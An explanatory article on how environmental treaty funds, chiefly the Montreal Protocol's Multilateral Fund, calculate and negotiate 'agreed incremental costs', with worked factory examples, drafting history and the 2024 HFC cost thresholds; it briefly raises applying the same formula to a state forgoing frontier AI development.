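# Agreed incremental cost: how environmental treaty funds decide what to pay, and what the formula would count for forgone frontier AI

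## What incremental cost means and why treaties pay it

Incremental cost is the extra cost of acting for the world's benefit, compared with what a country would have done anyway. The phrase belongs to environmental treaty law. In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on gases that destroy the ozone layer, agreed that rich countries would pay the "agreed incremental costs" that developing countries incur in complying. Two years later the drafters of the conventions on climate change and biological diversity took over the phrase and added the word "full". The arithmetic is a single subtraction:

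incremental cost = cost of the alternative − cost of the baseline

The alternative is the course of action that produces the global benefit. The baseline is the course of action, and its costs, assumed to happen without the fund's money. The subtraction isn't specific to the ozone layer or forests, so a state that gave up frontier AI development (training general-purpose AI models at or beyond the capability of the strongest existing ones) could present a claim in the same form. It would face the same choices about what to count in the alternative and in the baseline.

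Two funds have paid on this principle since the early 1990s. One of them, the Multilateral Fund, serves only the Montreal Protocol. The parties set it up in London in 1990. Kerr (1995), in *Adverse Selection and Participation in International Environmental Agreements*, recounts that the developed countries had realised their own cuts would achieve nothing if developing countries expanded their still small production of the same chemicals. The developing countries objected to limits that others had written, for a problem they had not caused. Rich countries contribute according to the United Nations scale of assessments. Their initial contributions totalled between $180 million and $240 million, and by 2009 they had contributed over $2.5 billion, according to Barrett (2009) in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*. Developing countries have the same voting power in the fund as the donors,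 a precedent that *Financing environmental policies in the South*, an analysis of the fund's work, described as "almost revolutionary".

The Global Environment Facility (GEF), which began as a pilot in 1991, has a broader scope. It serves the climate and biodiversity conventions, among others, and pays for agreed global environmental benefits through agencies such as the World Bank. According to the GEF Evaluation Office's *Evaluation of Incremental Cost Assessment* (2007), the original purpose of the incremental cost principle was to keep GEF money from replacing existing development finance. The GEF's administrator, Ian Johnson, said that for many donors the principle was central to the case for additional money, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations.

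### One factory, worked through

Suppose a factory fills 100,000 refrigerators a year with a coolant that damages the ozone layer. Its filling machine is nearly worn out, and the owner would have bought another of the same kind. To switch to a coolant that is harmless to the ozone layer but flammable, the owner must buy a machine with leak detectors, redesign the cabinet and retrain the staff. The new coolant and the parts that go with it also cost more, but the new machine saves some money by spoiling fewer units.

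| Dollars | Baseline (old coolant) | Alternative (new coolant) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, redesign and training | 200,000 | 900,000 | +700,000 |
| Coolant and parts, one year | 300,000 | 500,000 | +200,000 |
| Spoiled units, one year | 120,000 | 70,000 | −50,000 |
| Total | 620,000 | 1,470,000 | +850,000 |

The $700,000 is the incremental capital cost, the one-off extra cost of equipment, design and training. The $200,000 is the incremental operating cost, the extra running cost after conversion, and the $50,000 is a saving to subtract. So the owner spends $1.47 million, and the incremental cost is $850,000. The table includes only one year of running costs, although the new coolant will still cost more in the second and third years. The formula doesn't specify how many years to include, so somebody has to choose.

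"Incremental" excludes ordinary development spending. The owner needed a filling machine in any case, so the owner pays $200,000 of the outlay. "Full" means that the fund covers the entire incremental cost of $850,000, so paying 60 per cent of it would not be enough.

An incremental cost is "agreed", and so payable, only once the fund's governing body, or the fund and the recipient together, accept it. The table above is therefore a starting point for negotiation. The fund may think the leak detectors are too elaborate, or the owner may want the extra cost of the coolant covered for more than one year. The parties to the Montreal Protocol left less to dispute by drawing up a list of payable costs. In the biodiversity talks, even the definition was disputed. IISD reported that some took incremental costs to mean the costs of any additional activities the convention required, while others meant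 the costs of a project that would give global benefits, a reading that many developing countries challenged.

Much of the argument concerns gains that stay in the recipient country. Suppose the redesigned refrigerators use less electricity, and households there save $300,000 on their bills. The gross incremental cost is still $850,000, but the net incremental cost, which deducts those savings, is $550,000. Both figures subtract the $50,000 for spoiled units because the owner avoids that production cost. Buchholz and Rübbelke (2020), in *Overstraining International Climate Finance*, treat net and gross cost as the lower and upper bounds of what "agreed full incremental cost" can mean.

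The case for paying net cost is that a fund can support more projects, since the $300,000 saved here can help convert another factory. The case for paying gross cost is that it encourages cooperation. Buchholz and Rübbelke cite the economist David Pearce, who argued that gross payment favours lasting projects because local people who gain nothing have little reason to keep a project going. Cervigni (1998), in *Incremental Cost in the Convention on Biological Diversity*, modelled the bargain and found that both sides have reason to compromise by deducting only part of the domestic gain. Under one assumption about how each side values its gains, the deduction also shrinks as the income gap between the two sides widens. Montreal Protocol projects have generally received gross cost, according to the GEF Evaluation Office, so recipient countries have kept side benefits such as employment.

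### Why pay the extra cost and no more

A country that stops releasing an ozone-destroying gas bears the whole cost but receives only a small part of the benefit, because the gas would have spread through the entire atmosphere. Most governments will therefore do too little on their own. A side payment is a transfer that makes it worthwhile for a reluctant country to take part.

Barrett, an economist who studies treaty design, argues that the Montreal Protocol worked because it combined a payment with a threat. Reimbursing the agreed incremental cost only makes a developing country indifferent between joining and staying out. The threat is a ban on trade with non-parties in the controlled chemicals and in products containing them. It makes staying out the worse choice, and the parties never needed to impose it. The payment makes the threat easier to defend, since the countries under pressure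 to join do not have to bear the cost of joining.

In Kerr's account, however, trade sanctions and diplomatic pressure could not have forced China or India to control their production, and both fought hard for favourable terms before they would sign. Small open economies had very little bargaining power. The trade ban and the shrinking supply of the chemicals left countries outside the treaty worse off than before it existed, and Kerr thought some of these small economies might gain little from the agreement or even lose by it. Whether a country is "no worse off" therefore depends on the comparison, because it can be better off inside the treaty than outside it and still have preferred no treaty at all.

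Suppose the rest of the world values the ozone protection from converting the invented factory at $3 million. Conversion costs $850,000, which leaves a surplus of $2.15 million, and any payment between $850,000 and $3 million makes neither side worse off. Incremental cost is the lowest payment in that range. Swanson and Groom (2012), in *Regulating Global Biodiversity*, call it an "extreme point" contract, the kind that bargaining theory predicts when one side has no bargaining strength. Yet *Who will win the ozone game?*, a game-theoretic study of the Montreal Protocol, judged that developing countries were in a relatively strong position over side payments and argued that they failed to exploit it.

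A recipient paid only its net incremental cost gets no share of the surplus except its own part of the global benefit. In the climate case that Buchholz and Rübbelke work through, that part is the host country's gain from slower warming. A host paid gross cost also keeps the local benefits.

### Other ways to set the payment

Forgone profit is the income a recipient stops earning, whereas incremental cost, as funds usually calculate it, is the money the recipient spends. The difference is greatest when a treaty calls for closure. The owner of a chemical plant that shuts has little new equipment to buy and spends less, but loses the earnings of every later year. Swanson and Groom discuss the equivalent loss for land, which is the farm output a country gives up by leaving its habitat uncleared. Compensation for that output puts the country back where it would have been without a deal, so it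 too provides no surplus. Economists count such losses as costs, and a strict reading of the formula would include them. In practice, the GEF Evaluation Office found that GEF project documents counted short-term direct spending and left out opportunity costs, meaning the value of what a country gives up.

Paying a price per unit of result removes the need to investigate each project's costs. The Clean Development Mechanism, part of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change, let governments and firms in rich countries earn credits for emission cuts in developing ones. Suppose the refrigerator factory were paid by the kilogram. It uses 200 grams of the old coolant per refrigerator, or 20,000 kilograms a year, so its incremental cost of $850,000 comes to $42.50 per kilogram of annual use. If costlier factories have pushed the going price to $60, the owner collects $1.2 million and keeps $350,000.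 Barrett objects to permit trading because the price matches incremental cost only at the margin. Rich countries pay more than the sellers would have accepted for all the other cuts, and Barrett argues that this extra expense leads them to agree only to weak targets.

Another method is to start from the value of the result and divide the surplus over cost. An even split would give the factory's side $1.925 million, its costs plus half of the $2.15 million surplus. Swanson and Groom argue for sharing the surplus, though not for any particular fraction. They point out that the biodiversity convention includes the fair sharing of benefits from genetic resources among its objectives, while its funding rules are about reimbursing costs. They concede that paying incremental cost buys the most conservation per dollar, but they worry that the bargain will not last, and they expect countries to go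 on clearing land in protest at terms those countries consider unfair. Buchholz and Rübbelke argue instead that climate money should buy climate protection and that fairness between rich and poor countries needs separate instruments. Sharing the surplus also requires agreement on the value of an intact ozone layer or a standing forest, which is far harder to reach than agreement on the price of a filling machine.

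### What the payer cannot see

Nobody ever observes the baseline, because it is what the owner would have done without the fund's money. The incremental cost of the same factory installing the same equipment therefore depends on what we assume the owner would have done. If the owner would have patched up the worn-out machine at little expense, the $200,000 drops out of the baseline and the incremental cost rises to $1.05 million. If foreign customers were about to refuse the old coolant, the owner would have converted without being paid to, and the incremental cost is zero.

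This gives governments an awkward incentive, because one that already planned to act can claim less than one that didn't. In 1995 the GEF's council asked for "environmental reasonableness" in weighing domestic costs and benefits, to avoid penalising progressive countries, but the GEF Evaluation Office found that the term was never defined. Cervigni discusses a related problem, baselines that rest on distorted prices. If a government subsidises forest clearing, its baseline has less forest in it, and a payer may end up compensating the country for dropping a policy that was already harming it. These problems matter more for some projects than for others. When a factory swaps one chemical for another, it is fairly easy to describe what would happen with and without the project, but the GEF Evaluation Office found precise costs hard to establish for either case when a project trains officials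 or strengthens an institution.

The recipient also knows its own costs better than the payer does. Kerr analyses this as adverse selection, the problem of writing a contract with someone who has private information. A second factory might look identical to the refrigerator factory but cost $1.2 million to convert. A fund that cannot tell them apart, and wants both converted, has to offer each $1.2 million, so the owner of the cheaper factory gains $350,000 by claiming the higher cost.

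The fund can reduce that loss by offering a choice. Suppose converting half a factory costs half as much as converting all of it, and the fund offers $600,000 for half a conversion or a little over $1,025,000 for a whole one. The owner of the factory that costs more to convert chooses the half conversion and breaks even. The owner of the cheaper factory would clear $175,000 on a half conversion and slightly more on a whole one, and so converts everything. The overpayment falls by about half, but half of the more expensive factory stays on the old coolant. Kerr derives the general result that when countries know their costs and the payer does not, the payer does best by asking too little of every country except the one with the lowest costs.

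Kerr's preferred remedy is to sign the contract before anyone knows the costs. The 1990 London negotiations partly met this condition, because many developing countries knew little about their own use of ozone-depleting chemicals and even less about the cost of giving them up. Many of the Multilateral Fund's first payments were for surveys to find out. The surveys revealed some costs internationally, but Kerr noted that they may also have given governments and firms private knowledge they had lacked. She thought the fund was probably, in effect, paying some recipients more than their incremental cost. She did not regard this as pure waste, because the margin could encourage countries with cheap reductions to propose larger projects. Most projects in the first three years involved large countries or firms with some foreign ownership, and she could not tell whether those were the cheapest reductions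 available.

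## The Montreal Protocol's list of payable costs, 1990 to 1992

In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol promised to pay costs that hardly anyone had measured. Much of the bargaining was therefore about who would later decide, case by case, which costs qualified.

### How "all" met "agreed"

The original 1987 Protocol gave developing countries ten more years than rich ones to cut their use of CFCs, and in the meantime let them increase it to 0.3 kilograms per person. It set up no fund, and China and India stayed out. Talbot's *Recent Developments in the Montreal Protocol* reports that both had invested heavily in CFC technology and that the replacements were expensive. CFC-11 cost $0.50 a pound in 1987, while forecasts for 1994 put a substitute coolant, HFC-134a, at $3. Talbot adds that countries outside the treaty expected the industrialised countries to pay the whole cost of bringing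 them in.

The rich countries needed China, India, Brazil and Indonesia to switch from CFCs early, as well as sign the protocol. Talbot reports that if the four had joined and then used their full allowance, annual production of CFCs would have more than doubled.

The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) opened talks on funding in Nairobi in August 1989. According to UNEP's *Final Report* (1989), delegates recognised that financial support should compensate developing countries for the incremental cost of switching and give them an incentive to adhere to the treaty. They agreed that only parties should receive it.

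Nobody knew how large the bill would be. By March 1990 consultants had made a preliminary estimate of $1.2 billion for India up to 2010, discounted to 1990 at 8 per cent a year. If India kept using CFCs to refill existing equipment, the estimate fell to $120 million, plus about $140 million a year after 2010. Delegates doubted the consultants' assumption that substitutes would waste energy, and noted that the study left out savings from recycling.

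UNEP's *Report Of The Second Session Of The Second Meeting* (1990) reproduces two rival drafts from the same meeting. China, Finland, the Netherlands and the Group of 77, the developing countries' negotiating bloc, wanted a fund to pay "all the incremental costs" of developing countries. Rich countries would have to contribute in proportion to their use of the controlled substances in 1986. The United Kingdom proposed a fund that would pay "agreed incremental costs", with contributions divided by the United Nations scale of assessments and the World Bank administering the money. UNEP's executive director, Mostafa Tolba, combined the two drafts in his own text, which had the fund finance "all agreed incremental costs".

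The deal nearly failed in May, when one delegation told the working group that the money should come from the World Bank's existing resources, with no new contributions required from donors. UNEP's *Report Of The Second Session Of The Third Meeting* (1990) records the "deep dismay" of the Group of 77 and China, who insisted on grants, on top of existing aid, from a fund under the parties' control. Even the World Bank's representative said the bank could take responsibility only if the funding was additional. Tolba's proposals for the London meeting, in UNEP's *Draft Decisions on the Financial Mechanism* (1990), would have made developing countries' duty to comply "subject to" finance and technology transfer. Article 5 of the treaty includes a softer version of that link.

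### The precedent the donors feared

By the time ministers met in London in late June, the debate had shifted from whether to pay to what paying might imply for other negotiations. UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) records that an unnamed "major potential contributor" accepted the programme on condition that it created no new bureaucracy and was not treated as a precedent for other negotiations, "where conditions might well be different". The description fits the United States, which took on 25 per cent of the contributions, the highest share allowed.

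The worry was reasonable, because Tolba had told delegates in Nairobi that the ozone mechanism would probably provide the blueprint for controlling greenhouse gases, and paying the incremental cost of replacing coal and oil would require far more money. The first scale of contributions for ozone was modest, at $53.3 million a year, or $160 million over three years. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, offered at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers of ozone-depleting gases joined.

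India's representative said in London that the original Protocol had discriminated against developing countries and that the amended text met many of their concerns. She and her Chinese counterpart promised to recommend the amended text to their governments. Zhao (2002), in *The Multilateral Fund and China's Compliance with the Montreal Protocol*, found that access to the fund was a major reason for China's ratification.

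Article 10 of the amended Protocol contains the bargain. Under it, the financial mechanism "shall meet all agreed incremental costs" of developing countries so that they can comply with the controls. The other provisions in UNEP's *Article 10* divide fairly evenly between the two sides:

- Contributions must be additional to other transfers, and the fund may spend money in a country only with that country's concurrence. Developing countries had asked for both.
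- Rich countries contribute by the United Nations scale, as Britain had proposed.
- The fund pays "on a grant or concessional basis as appropriate", so cheap loans are possible. In the May talks many delegates wanted a grant whenever a cost left the country with a net burden, which would leave loans for conversions that pay for themselves.
- If a country chooses to have another fund meet part of a cost, the Multilateral Fund doesn't pay that part again.
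- The last paragraph makes the arrangement "without prejudice" to any future arrangement on other environmental issues.

That last paragraph protected the donors legally but did little to discourage imitation. By the end of 1992, the climate and biodiversity conventions had borrowed the phrase. Patlis (1992) called the fund "a prototype" in the subtitle of *The Multilateral Fund of the Montreal Protocol*. *Financing environmental policies in the South* ends with five lessons from the fund for other treaties, particularly on climate.

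### The list, from chemical plant to appliance

Article 10 left the content of "incremental costs" to an indicative list. The parties adopted one in London as an appendix to their decision on the fund (UNEP's *Annex IV*), and adopted it again in Copenhagen in November 1992 with almost no change of wording (UNEP's *Annex VIII*). Its three categories cover costs to the plants that make the gas, the factories that use it, and the owners of the finished appliances.

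The first category, supply of substitutes, concerns the chemical plants. A producer that converts an existing plant can claim for patents and designs, capital equipment, retraining, and research to adapt the technology to local conditions. It can claim royalties only to the extent that they exceed those on the old process. If a plant closes early or stands idle, the fund can cover the resulting cost, but only if no converted or new capacity replaces it. If a new plant does replace the lost capacity, the fund can instead pay to build one of equivalent size, including patents, equipment, training and adaptation. The category also includes net operating cost, with raw materials, and the cost of importing substitutes, which matters to a country that stops making the gas and buys a replacement abroad.

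Negotiators spent a good deal of time on patents. Tolba explained in March 1990 that firms had patented many of the new technologies in only a few countries. Anyone could use them elsewhere, but the patent was useless without know-how that only the owner had. He also reported that the head of the World Intellectual Property Organization, the United Nations patent agency, thought governments could do little with private firms beyond persuading them and offering incentives. One developing country argued in London that technology should be transferred free of charge. The parties instead put patents and royalties on the list of payable costs, so donors would pay the owners for access.

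The refrigerator factory from the earlier example falls under the second heading, "Use in manufacturing as an intermediate good". This heading covers the factory's new filling machine, cabinet redesign and staff retraining, as well as patents, royalties, research and development, and operating costs, including the more expensive coolant. But it has no item for idle plant or replacement capacity, so a refrigerator maker that shuts, unlike a chemical producer, cannot point to a listed cost for closing.

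The third heading, end use, covers people who already own equipment containing the gas. It includes the cost of modifying or replacing that equipment early, of collecting, managing and recycling the gas, and of destroying it where that is cost-effective. The last item is technical assistance to reduce consumption and leaks. A cold-store owner can therefore claim the cost of replacing a working chiller early, but the list has no entry for the new chiller's higher running costs.

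### Four principles for judging a claim

Each item on the list is only a category of cost, and whoever assesses a request must also apply four general principles, which are in tension with one another.

The fund should choose the most cost-effective and efficient option, taking into account the recipient's national industrial strategy. A least-cost rule alone might often favour shutting a small plant and importing the substitute, so the same principle requires careful thought about other uses for the existing plant and about how to avoid deindustrialisation and loss of export revenue. Negotiators added those concerns to the draft in May 1990. The additions gave a government grounds to ask for conversion even when closure would be cheaper, but did not fix how much extra the fund should pay.

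Assessors must also check for double counting, which is most likely where claims in different cost categories overlap. Suppose the fund pays a chemical company to convert its plant, and the company sets the price of its new coolant high enough to recover the same investment. If the fund then pays a refrigerator factory the full difference in coolant price, it pays for the conversion twice.

Savings and benefits count "on a case-by-case basis", at both the project level and what the text calls the strategic level. This wording reflects the dispute over net and gross cost. The parties agreed that savings mattered but left later criteria to determine which ones to deduct.

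Finally, the payments are "an incentive for early adoption" of ozone-friendly technology, and each sector should have its own time scale for payment. The May draft used "reimbursement" where the London text has "funding", which better fits paying a firm before it converts. Treating the payments as an incentive also gives donors a reason to stop paying operating costs after a while, even if the new coolant remains more expensive for decades, because a firm needs no incentive to keep using equipment it has already installed.

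### What the drafters left out or put off

Earlier drafts show which costs the parties considered and dropped. Delegates put square brackets around wording they had not agreed.

| | Nairobi, August 1989 | Geneva, March 1990 | London, June 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost jobs | Listed, with doubts about measurement | Absent | Absent |
| Extra running costs | Absent | Listed for producers and manufacturers; in brackets for end users | Listed for producers and manufacturers |
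| Ventures mostly owned by rich-country firms | Left to agreements with each government | Excluded, in brackets | No exclusion |
| Costs not on the list | List open-ended | Parties' guidelines decide | Executive Committee decides |

Some of the changes favoured the recipient countries. Running costs, which can exceed the price of a factory's machinery over its life, were added to the list between the Nairobi and Geneva meetings. The proposed bar on foreign-controlled ventures was dropped in May, when the working group agreed to make no distinction between national and international industries.

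The list omits wider economic losses. The Nairobi draft included loss of employment, though delegates noted that it would be hard to measure and that they had not yet decided whether to cover it. Later versions left it out. Lost exports appear only in the principles, as something for assessors to avoid, and slower growth does not appear anywhere. The list also leaves unclear whether the "costs" of an idle plant include the profits it would have earned, a question the fund later had to address when chemical plants closed.

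The length of payment is also open, because recurring costs are payable "only for a transition period to be defined". In the refrigerator factory example, the extra running cost was $150,000 a year after the saving on spoiled units. Added to the $700,000 for equipment, redesign and training, this gives a claim of $850,000 for a one-year transition or $1.3 million for a four-year transition, and either is consistent with the treaty.

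### Fourteen members and their votes

Under the May draft, the parties would set the time scales and the rules for costs not on the list. The London text gave both tasks to the Executive Committee, subject to any criteria the parties might adopt. This transferred a lot of power, because a meeting of all the parties can settle principles once a year but cannot examine the accounts of individual factories.

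The committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from developed ones, and the chair alternates each year. The first developing-country members were Brazil, Egypt, Ghana, Jordan, Malaysia, Mexico and Venezuela. The fund was meant to bring China and India into the treaty, but they had not yet joined and had no seat. Under its original terms of reference, the committee approves every project with agreed incremental costs above $500,000, so the refrigerator factory's claim would have come before it. It can also review a smaller claim if the developing country disputes the decision.

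Members try for consensus. If that fails, a decision needs two-thirds of those voting, including a majority of each group. With all fourteen voting, that means ten votes, at least four from each group. A proposal backed by all seven developing countries but only three donors would fail despite having ten votes. Four members of either group can therefore block any proposal.

Equal votes don't have equal effects, however, because a failed vote leaves things as they were. A cost that isn't on the list stays unpaid until the committee agrees to pay it, so four donors can keep it out indefinitely. Four developing countries can likewise stop the donors from adopting a new restriction. But each large project also needs approval, and the money stays in the fund until the project gets it.

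The definition grew decision by decision, because the committee could settle only the questions that reached it. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993), fifteen pages of project criteria and guidelines follow the two-page Indicative List. The handbook describes the parties' decisions as "an important supplementary body of law". By December 2014 the fund had financed about $3.198 billion of activities, according to *Patents and the Role of the Multilateral Fund* (2014), a paper from the environmental policy institute IGSD. The definition has kept growing with each new family of gases. When the parties extended the Protocol to HFCs, they asked the committee for new cost guidelines. A UNEP document for the parties' 37th meeting includes the rule that firms that had switched from CFCs or HCFCs to HFCs may claim for a further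 conversion on the same terms as a first one.

### The quarrel over a list that hardened

The parties had called the list indicative, but in *Modification in the Indicative List of Categories of Incremental Costs* (1994), the Government of India complained that it had "acquired the force of law". The list was becoming "immutable", India said, although its text expressly allowed the committee to accept other costs.

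India's main objection was that the list did not account for growth. It provided for converting existing factories, but demand for refrigerators in developing countries was rising fast, and without the Protocol firms would have built new factories using CFCs. India considered the extra cost of building them for other coolants to be a cost of complying with the treaty too. It wanted the baseline in the subtraction to include future factories, while the list's baseline included only existing ones.

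India also warned that the rule rewarded delay. An owner planning a second refrigerator factory, at the same prices as the first, would pay $900,000 of their own money to equip it for the new coolant, or $200,000 to equip it for the old one. If they chose the old coolant, the factory would then count as an existing facility, and they could ask the fund to pay for converting it. If the fund paid the full $900,000 for the conversion, the owner would save $700,000, but the owner and the fund together would spend $1.1 million instead of $900,000, and the factory would use the damaging coolant in the meantime. Refusing to fund capacity added after a cut-off date would remove this incentive, but it would also leave the owner to bear the whole extra cost of growth, which was India's original complaint.

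According to India's letter, several members of the committee replied that they needed a mandate from the parties' working group before they could consider the proposal, and several others disagreed. The donors also had a better argument available in the treaty's preamble, which since London had described the magnitude of the necessary funds as "predictable". A promise to equip every future factory in a growing economy would be hard to reconcile with that. It would also be hard to assess, because an assessor can inspect a standing factory but must rely on the owner's forecast for a future one. India suggested taking growth rates from each country's own phase-out programme and reviewing them every three to five years, which would have made the forecasts official but no easier to check.

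The argument was heated partly because of the sums involved. *The phase continues* (1995), an article in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, reported that India's phase-out was expected to cost the fund $2 billion and that India had received just over $10 million. The comparison is unfairly harsh, because it sets a few years' payments against the cost of a programme with many years left to run.

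In UNEP's 1994 *Decision VI/18*, the parties referred the amendment, by then a joint proposal of India and Malaysia, to their working group. The list now in force, in UNEP's *Indicative list of categories of incremental costs*, is still the 1992 text and has no entry for future demand.

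## Converting a factory: extra capital, extra running costs and a ceiling per kilogram

The Indicative List names the kinds of cost a manufacturer may claim but sets no prices. In 1995, while developing countries were phasing out CFCs, the Executive Committee introduced two limits that still shape every grant. One is the cost-effectiveness threshold, the most the fund will normally pay per kilogram of substance phased out in a given sector. The committee set it at $13.76 for domestic refrigeration, $15.21 for commercial refrigeration and $7.83 for rigid polyurethane foam. The other is the cut-off date, which was 25 July 1995 for CFCs. The fund pays no compensation for capacity built after that date.

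As the committee moved from one family of gases to the next, it kept both limits and some of the numbers. The HCFC guidelines repeat the 1995 figures for foam and commercial refrigeration, according to the *Decision XXXVII/6 Replenishment Task Force Report* (2026) by the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), which advises the parties on technology and costs. The figure for domestic refrigeration is unchanged in the committee's newest table, which is for HFCs.

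HFCs do not damage the ozone layer, but they warm the climate strongly. In October 2016 the parties agreed in the Kigali Amendment to phase them down. Decision XXVIII/2, adopted with the amendment, listed the categories of cost to count. It also gave the committee two years to write guidelines with thresholds, according to UNEP.

The committee took eight years to agree on the guidelines. It had a draft template by November 2017, when the Multilateral Fund's *Decision 80/76* (2017) added several of the parties' instructions to it. The following June, the Multilateral Fund's *Decision 81/67* (2018) postponed questions about safety, the disposal of unwanted gases and the national quantities from which to subtract funded reductions. Members reached agreement in decision 95/86 of December 2024, and UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2025) sets out the guidelines.

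### From kilograms to a grant

Suppose a plant uses 100 tonnes of an HFC a year to fill 100,000 residential air conditioners with one kilogram each. The owner wants to switch to a flammable gas that barely affects the climate. This example uses invented costs for the owner and the committee's actual limits.

The calculation begins with eligible consumption, which is the gas used in equipment installed before the cut-off date. That date is 1 January 2020 for most developing countries and 1 January 2024 for ten countries on a later timetable, including India, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. If 20 of the plant's 100 tonnes went through a line added in 2022, in a country with the earlier date, only 80 tonnes would count. Gas that a very hot country uses under an exemption from the HFC limits also doesn't count while the exemption lasts. Suppose all 100 tonnes qualify.

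The owner has quotes totaling $1.1 million for charging machines, gas detectors, ventilation, product redesign and training. The guidelines cover the cost of introducing flammable or toxic gases safely, so the detectors and ventilation count. They also cover research to adapt the new gas, and patents and royalties where these are necessary and cost-effective. But $200,000 of the total is for automation that would make the line run faster. The fund deducts this as a technological upgrade because it would benefit the owner whatever gas the product used, leaving an eligible capital cost of $900,000.

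The new model also costs more to build. Its parts add $10 per unit and its coolant is $1 cheaper, so the net extra running cost is $9 per unit, or $900,000 a year. For residential air conditioning, the committee pays at most $7.60 of running costs per kilogram, which comes to $760,000 for this plant. This brings the total for capital and running costs to $1.66 million.

The threshold for residential air conditioning is $13.60 per kilogram, covering capital and running costs together. UNEP reports that the committee may allow small firms more than the listed running costs, but only "within the applicable cost-effectiveness threshold", a condition that makes sense only if running costs count towards the threshold. If it covered capital costs alone, the owner could collect up to $21.20 per kilogram in all. The plant's ceiling is therefore 100,000 kilograms times $13.60, or $1.36 million. If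 $760,000 of that goes on running costs, $600,000 is left towards equipment costing $900,000.

The fund also does not pay for any share of the plant owned by a company from a developed country. If that share is 30 per cent, the grant drops to $952,000. The fund makes a similar deduction for exports to developed countries, on the reasoning that it exists to help developing countries meet their own obligations.

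| Step | Dollars |
|---|---|
| Equipment, redesign and training, as quoted | 1,100,000 |
| Faster automation, deducted as an upgrade | −200,000 |
| Eligible capital cost | 900,000 |
| Running costs, limited to $7.60 per kilogram | 760,000 |
| Capital and running costs together | 1,660,000 |
| Ceiling: 100,000 kg at $13.60 | 1,360,000 |
| Foreign share of 30 per cent | −408,000 |
| Grant | 952,000 |

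The plant received less because the fund applied the ceiling before deducting the 30 per cent foreign share. If the fund had deducted that share first, the claim would have fallen from $1.66 million to $1,162,000, which is under the ceiling, and the plant would have received $210,000 more. Deducting the foreign share last amounts to applying the ceiling only to the locally owned part of the plant's gas. TEAP uses the same order when it estimates the fund's needs, multiplying tonnage by a rate per kilogram and then deducting 15 per cent for foreign ownership across all manufacturing.

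A strict reading of the formula gives a first-year incremental cost of $1.8 million, made up of $900,000 for equipment and $900,000 for more expensive parts. The local owners' 70 per cent share is $1.26 million, so the grant covers about three-quarters of their share. The fund spends more than the plant receives because it also pays the agency that manages the project. At the average rate TEAP uses, 9.6 per cent, this adds about $91,000.

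### The rates of 2024

The committee set separate rates for five sectors. The rates apply to refrigeration and air-conditioning firms that use more than 15 tonnes of HFCs a year and to foam makers that use more than 20 tonnes.

| Dollars per kilogram | Threshold | Running-cost limit | Left for capital if running costs reach their limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic refrigeration | 13.76 | 5.75 | 8.01 |
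| Commercial refrigeration | 16.50 | 5.50 | 11.00 |
| Residential air conditioning | 13.60 | 7.60 | 6.00 |
| Commercial air conditioning | 15.00 | 7.90 | 7.10 |
| Polyurethane foam | 9.00 | 5.20 | 3.80 |

In every other sector, including industrial and transport refrigeration, the committee decides case by case. Running costs can take up a third of the money in commercial refrigeration and well over half in foam and residential air conditioning, so a foam maker with high running costs has less left for machinery.

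Small firms can get more per kilogram, since a gas detector costs much the same whether a production line uses five tonnes a year or fifty. The threshold is 32 per cent higher for refrigeration and air-conditioning firms that use 15 tonnes or less, and 40 per cent higher for foam makers that use 20 tonnes or less. Firms just over these limits lose the whole increase, so a maker of shop freezers that uses 15 tonnes has a ceiling of $326,700, while one that uses 16 tonnes has a ceiling of $264,000. The larger firm would have to use nearly 20 tonnes to have the same ceiling as the smaller one.

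Owners could exploit such a step by presenting one production line as a small business. To prevent this, the committee counts all the HFCs a firm uses, whichever line it wants to convert. A firm doesn't qualify as small if it makes more than 40,000 units a year, even if most contain no HFCs, or if a multinational owns any part of it.

The smallest workshops, which use under 1.5 tonnes, can receive up to 2.5 times the threshold if the country bundles them into an "umbrella" project. The average for the bundle must stay within 1.5 times the threshold, or within the small-firm rate if the bundle contains only small firms. The country must also include every remaining firm in the sector and promise never to ask for money for that sector again. Cheap conversions at larger factories can thus offset expensive ones at workshops, and donors learn the sector's final cost to them.

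### How many years of dearer parts

A quarter of a century after the Indicative List left the transition period undefined, the parties were still arguing about its length. At talks in Vienna before the Kigali Amendment, negotiators agreed on most of the categories of cost, but Down To Earth's *Negotiators have prepared a draft text to address all the challenges* reported in its headline that the text dealt with everything "except funding". The draft, in UNEP's *Vienna solutions for challenges on funding issues and flexibility of implementation*, includes a proposal to pay running costs for at least five years and leaves the decision to the negotiations on the amendment.

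For the air-conditioner plant, five years of extra running costs would come to $4.5 million, more than three times its present ceiling for all costs combined. The argument for paying that much is that the owner bears the extra cost in every one of those years. An owner who is paid for only one year must compete in the second against firms that still buy the cheaper parts, perhaps in countries that have not yet begun to cut back. Taken literally, "full" incremental cost sets no limit on the number of years covered.

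Those who want a short period can cite the list's early-adoption principle, which UNEP restates. Parts and coolants may also become cheaper as more factories order them, so a fund that commits to five years at first-year prices could overpay. If the price difference lasts, the owner can eventually pass some of it on to customers, provided competitors face the same rules.

The committee has fixed a sum per kilogram for running costs, although its guidelines still leave it to determine how long those costs are payable. For the invented plant, $7.60 covers about ten months of a $9 difference in running costs. If the difference were $3, the same sum would last two and a half years. A fixed sum is easy to budget for and gives owners a reason to choose technology that is cheap to run, but it also leaves them with the whole risk that the new parts stay expensive.

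A small firm may ask for more than the listed running cost if it can show that no low-warming alternative is feasible at that cost. This is the only exception, and the committee will consider each case individually. The threshold still applies, so a firm already at its ceiling can gain running-cost money only by giving up money for equipment.

### Paying for the same factory again

Many of the factories that must now give up HFCs adopted them with the fund's help. TEAP lists HCFC projects in which air-conditioner makers switched to R-410A and refrigeration firms to R-404A. These HFC blends are now both among the most heavily used HFCs in developing countries, measured by their effect on the climate.

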